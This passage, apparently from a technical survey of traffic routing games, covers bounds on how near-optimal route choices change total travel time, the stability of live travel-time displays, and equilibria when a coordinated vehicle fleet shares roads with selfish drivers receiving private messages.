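For small ε, total travel time can fall by at most about √ε with affine costs and √(dε) with polynomial costs of degree d, for any number of roads and populations. The largest increase is of the same order. On series-parallel networks, where all drivers share an origin and a destination, the effects are much smaller. Total travel time can rise by a factor of at most 1 + ε and fall by about hε, where h is the largest number of edges on a route. Changes of order √ε don't require long routes, since Cheng and Jiang also find them on Braess networks whose routes have at most three edges.

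These bounds also matter for a planner who sends public signals, since the equilibrium cost C(μ) at each belief may be off by a factor of roughly 1 ± √ε, or about 10% in the worst case when the tolerance ε is 1%. On the six road networks of Griesbach and colleagues, the best public scheme reduced the cost by only about half a percent compared with saying nothing. So on a badly structured network, which of the nearly fastest routes drivers happen to choose may matter more than what the planner tells them about the state.

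Cheng and Jiang treat ε as given. Hu and Ferguson cite 2009 research by Chorus, Arentze and Timmermans to support the view that travellers' compliance depends on how they interpret the advice, but do not estimate compliance themselves. The two-player laboratory game of Georgalos and colleagues doesn't show how many minutes a driver would give up to follow an app's advice either.

Drivers may also respond to live information faster than traffic can settle. Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, model parallel routes on which the density of traffic and the drivers' choices change together. Drivers tend towards the route with the lowest displayed time but don't all pick it, and a parameter η measures how sharply they respond. A free-flowing equilibrium is unique and stable if the displayed time on every route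 rises with the density there at a rate below

2m/(λη),

where λ is the incoming traffic and m is the lowest rate at which a route's outflow rises with its density. If traffic doubles, or drivers become twice as responsive, the display has to react half as strongly to stay within the bound. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a steeper display may also be stable.

### Fleets on the same roads

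The models so far assume that every driver acts alone. Delivery companies and robotaxi operators route many vehicles together and take into account the delay that their vehicles cause one another. *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that such a fleet shares with selfish drivers. A coordinator minimises the fleet's expected total travel time, each selfish driver minimises their own, and the coordinator and drivers all receive private messages about the state.

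They prove that an equilibrium exists if travel times are convex in traffic. It is unique if travel times are also strictly increasing and, on every road and in every state,

2c′(f + g) > f·c″(f + g),

where f is the fleet's traffic on the road and g is everyone else's.

Affine costs always meet the condition, since their second derivative is zero. The Bureau of Public Roads formula doesn't always meet it, because travel times grow with the fourth power of traffic. The inequality becomes 8(f + g) > 12f, which fails when the fleet makes up two thirds or more of the traffic on a road. In that case the theorem no longer rules out several equilibria, though it doesn't imply that they exist.

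In one example, the fleet and the selfish drivers each have one unit of traffic. The travel time is 4x + W on road 1 and 8x on road 2, where x is the total traffic on the road. W is 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The coordinator receives no useful message. Each selfish driver receives message 1 or message 2. Half of them get message 1 if W = 0, and two thirds get it if W = 1.

At equilibrium, two thirds of the fleet's vehicles use road 1, as do 5/12 of the selfish drivers with message 1 and 11/12 of those with message 2. The travel time on both roads is 5⅓ if W = 0 and 6 if W = 1. No driver knows the state, but the selfish drivers' choices make the traffic the same as if every driver did. Noisy private messages therefore don't reduce congestion by themselves, and a planner would have to design them for that purpose. Ambrogio and colleagues leave the problem of designing messages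 when a fleet is on the road to future work.
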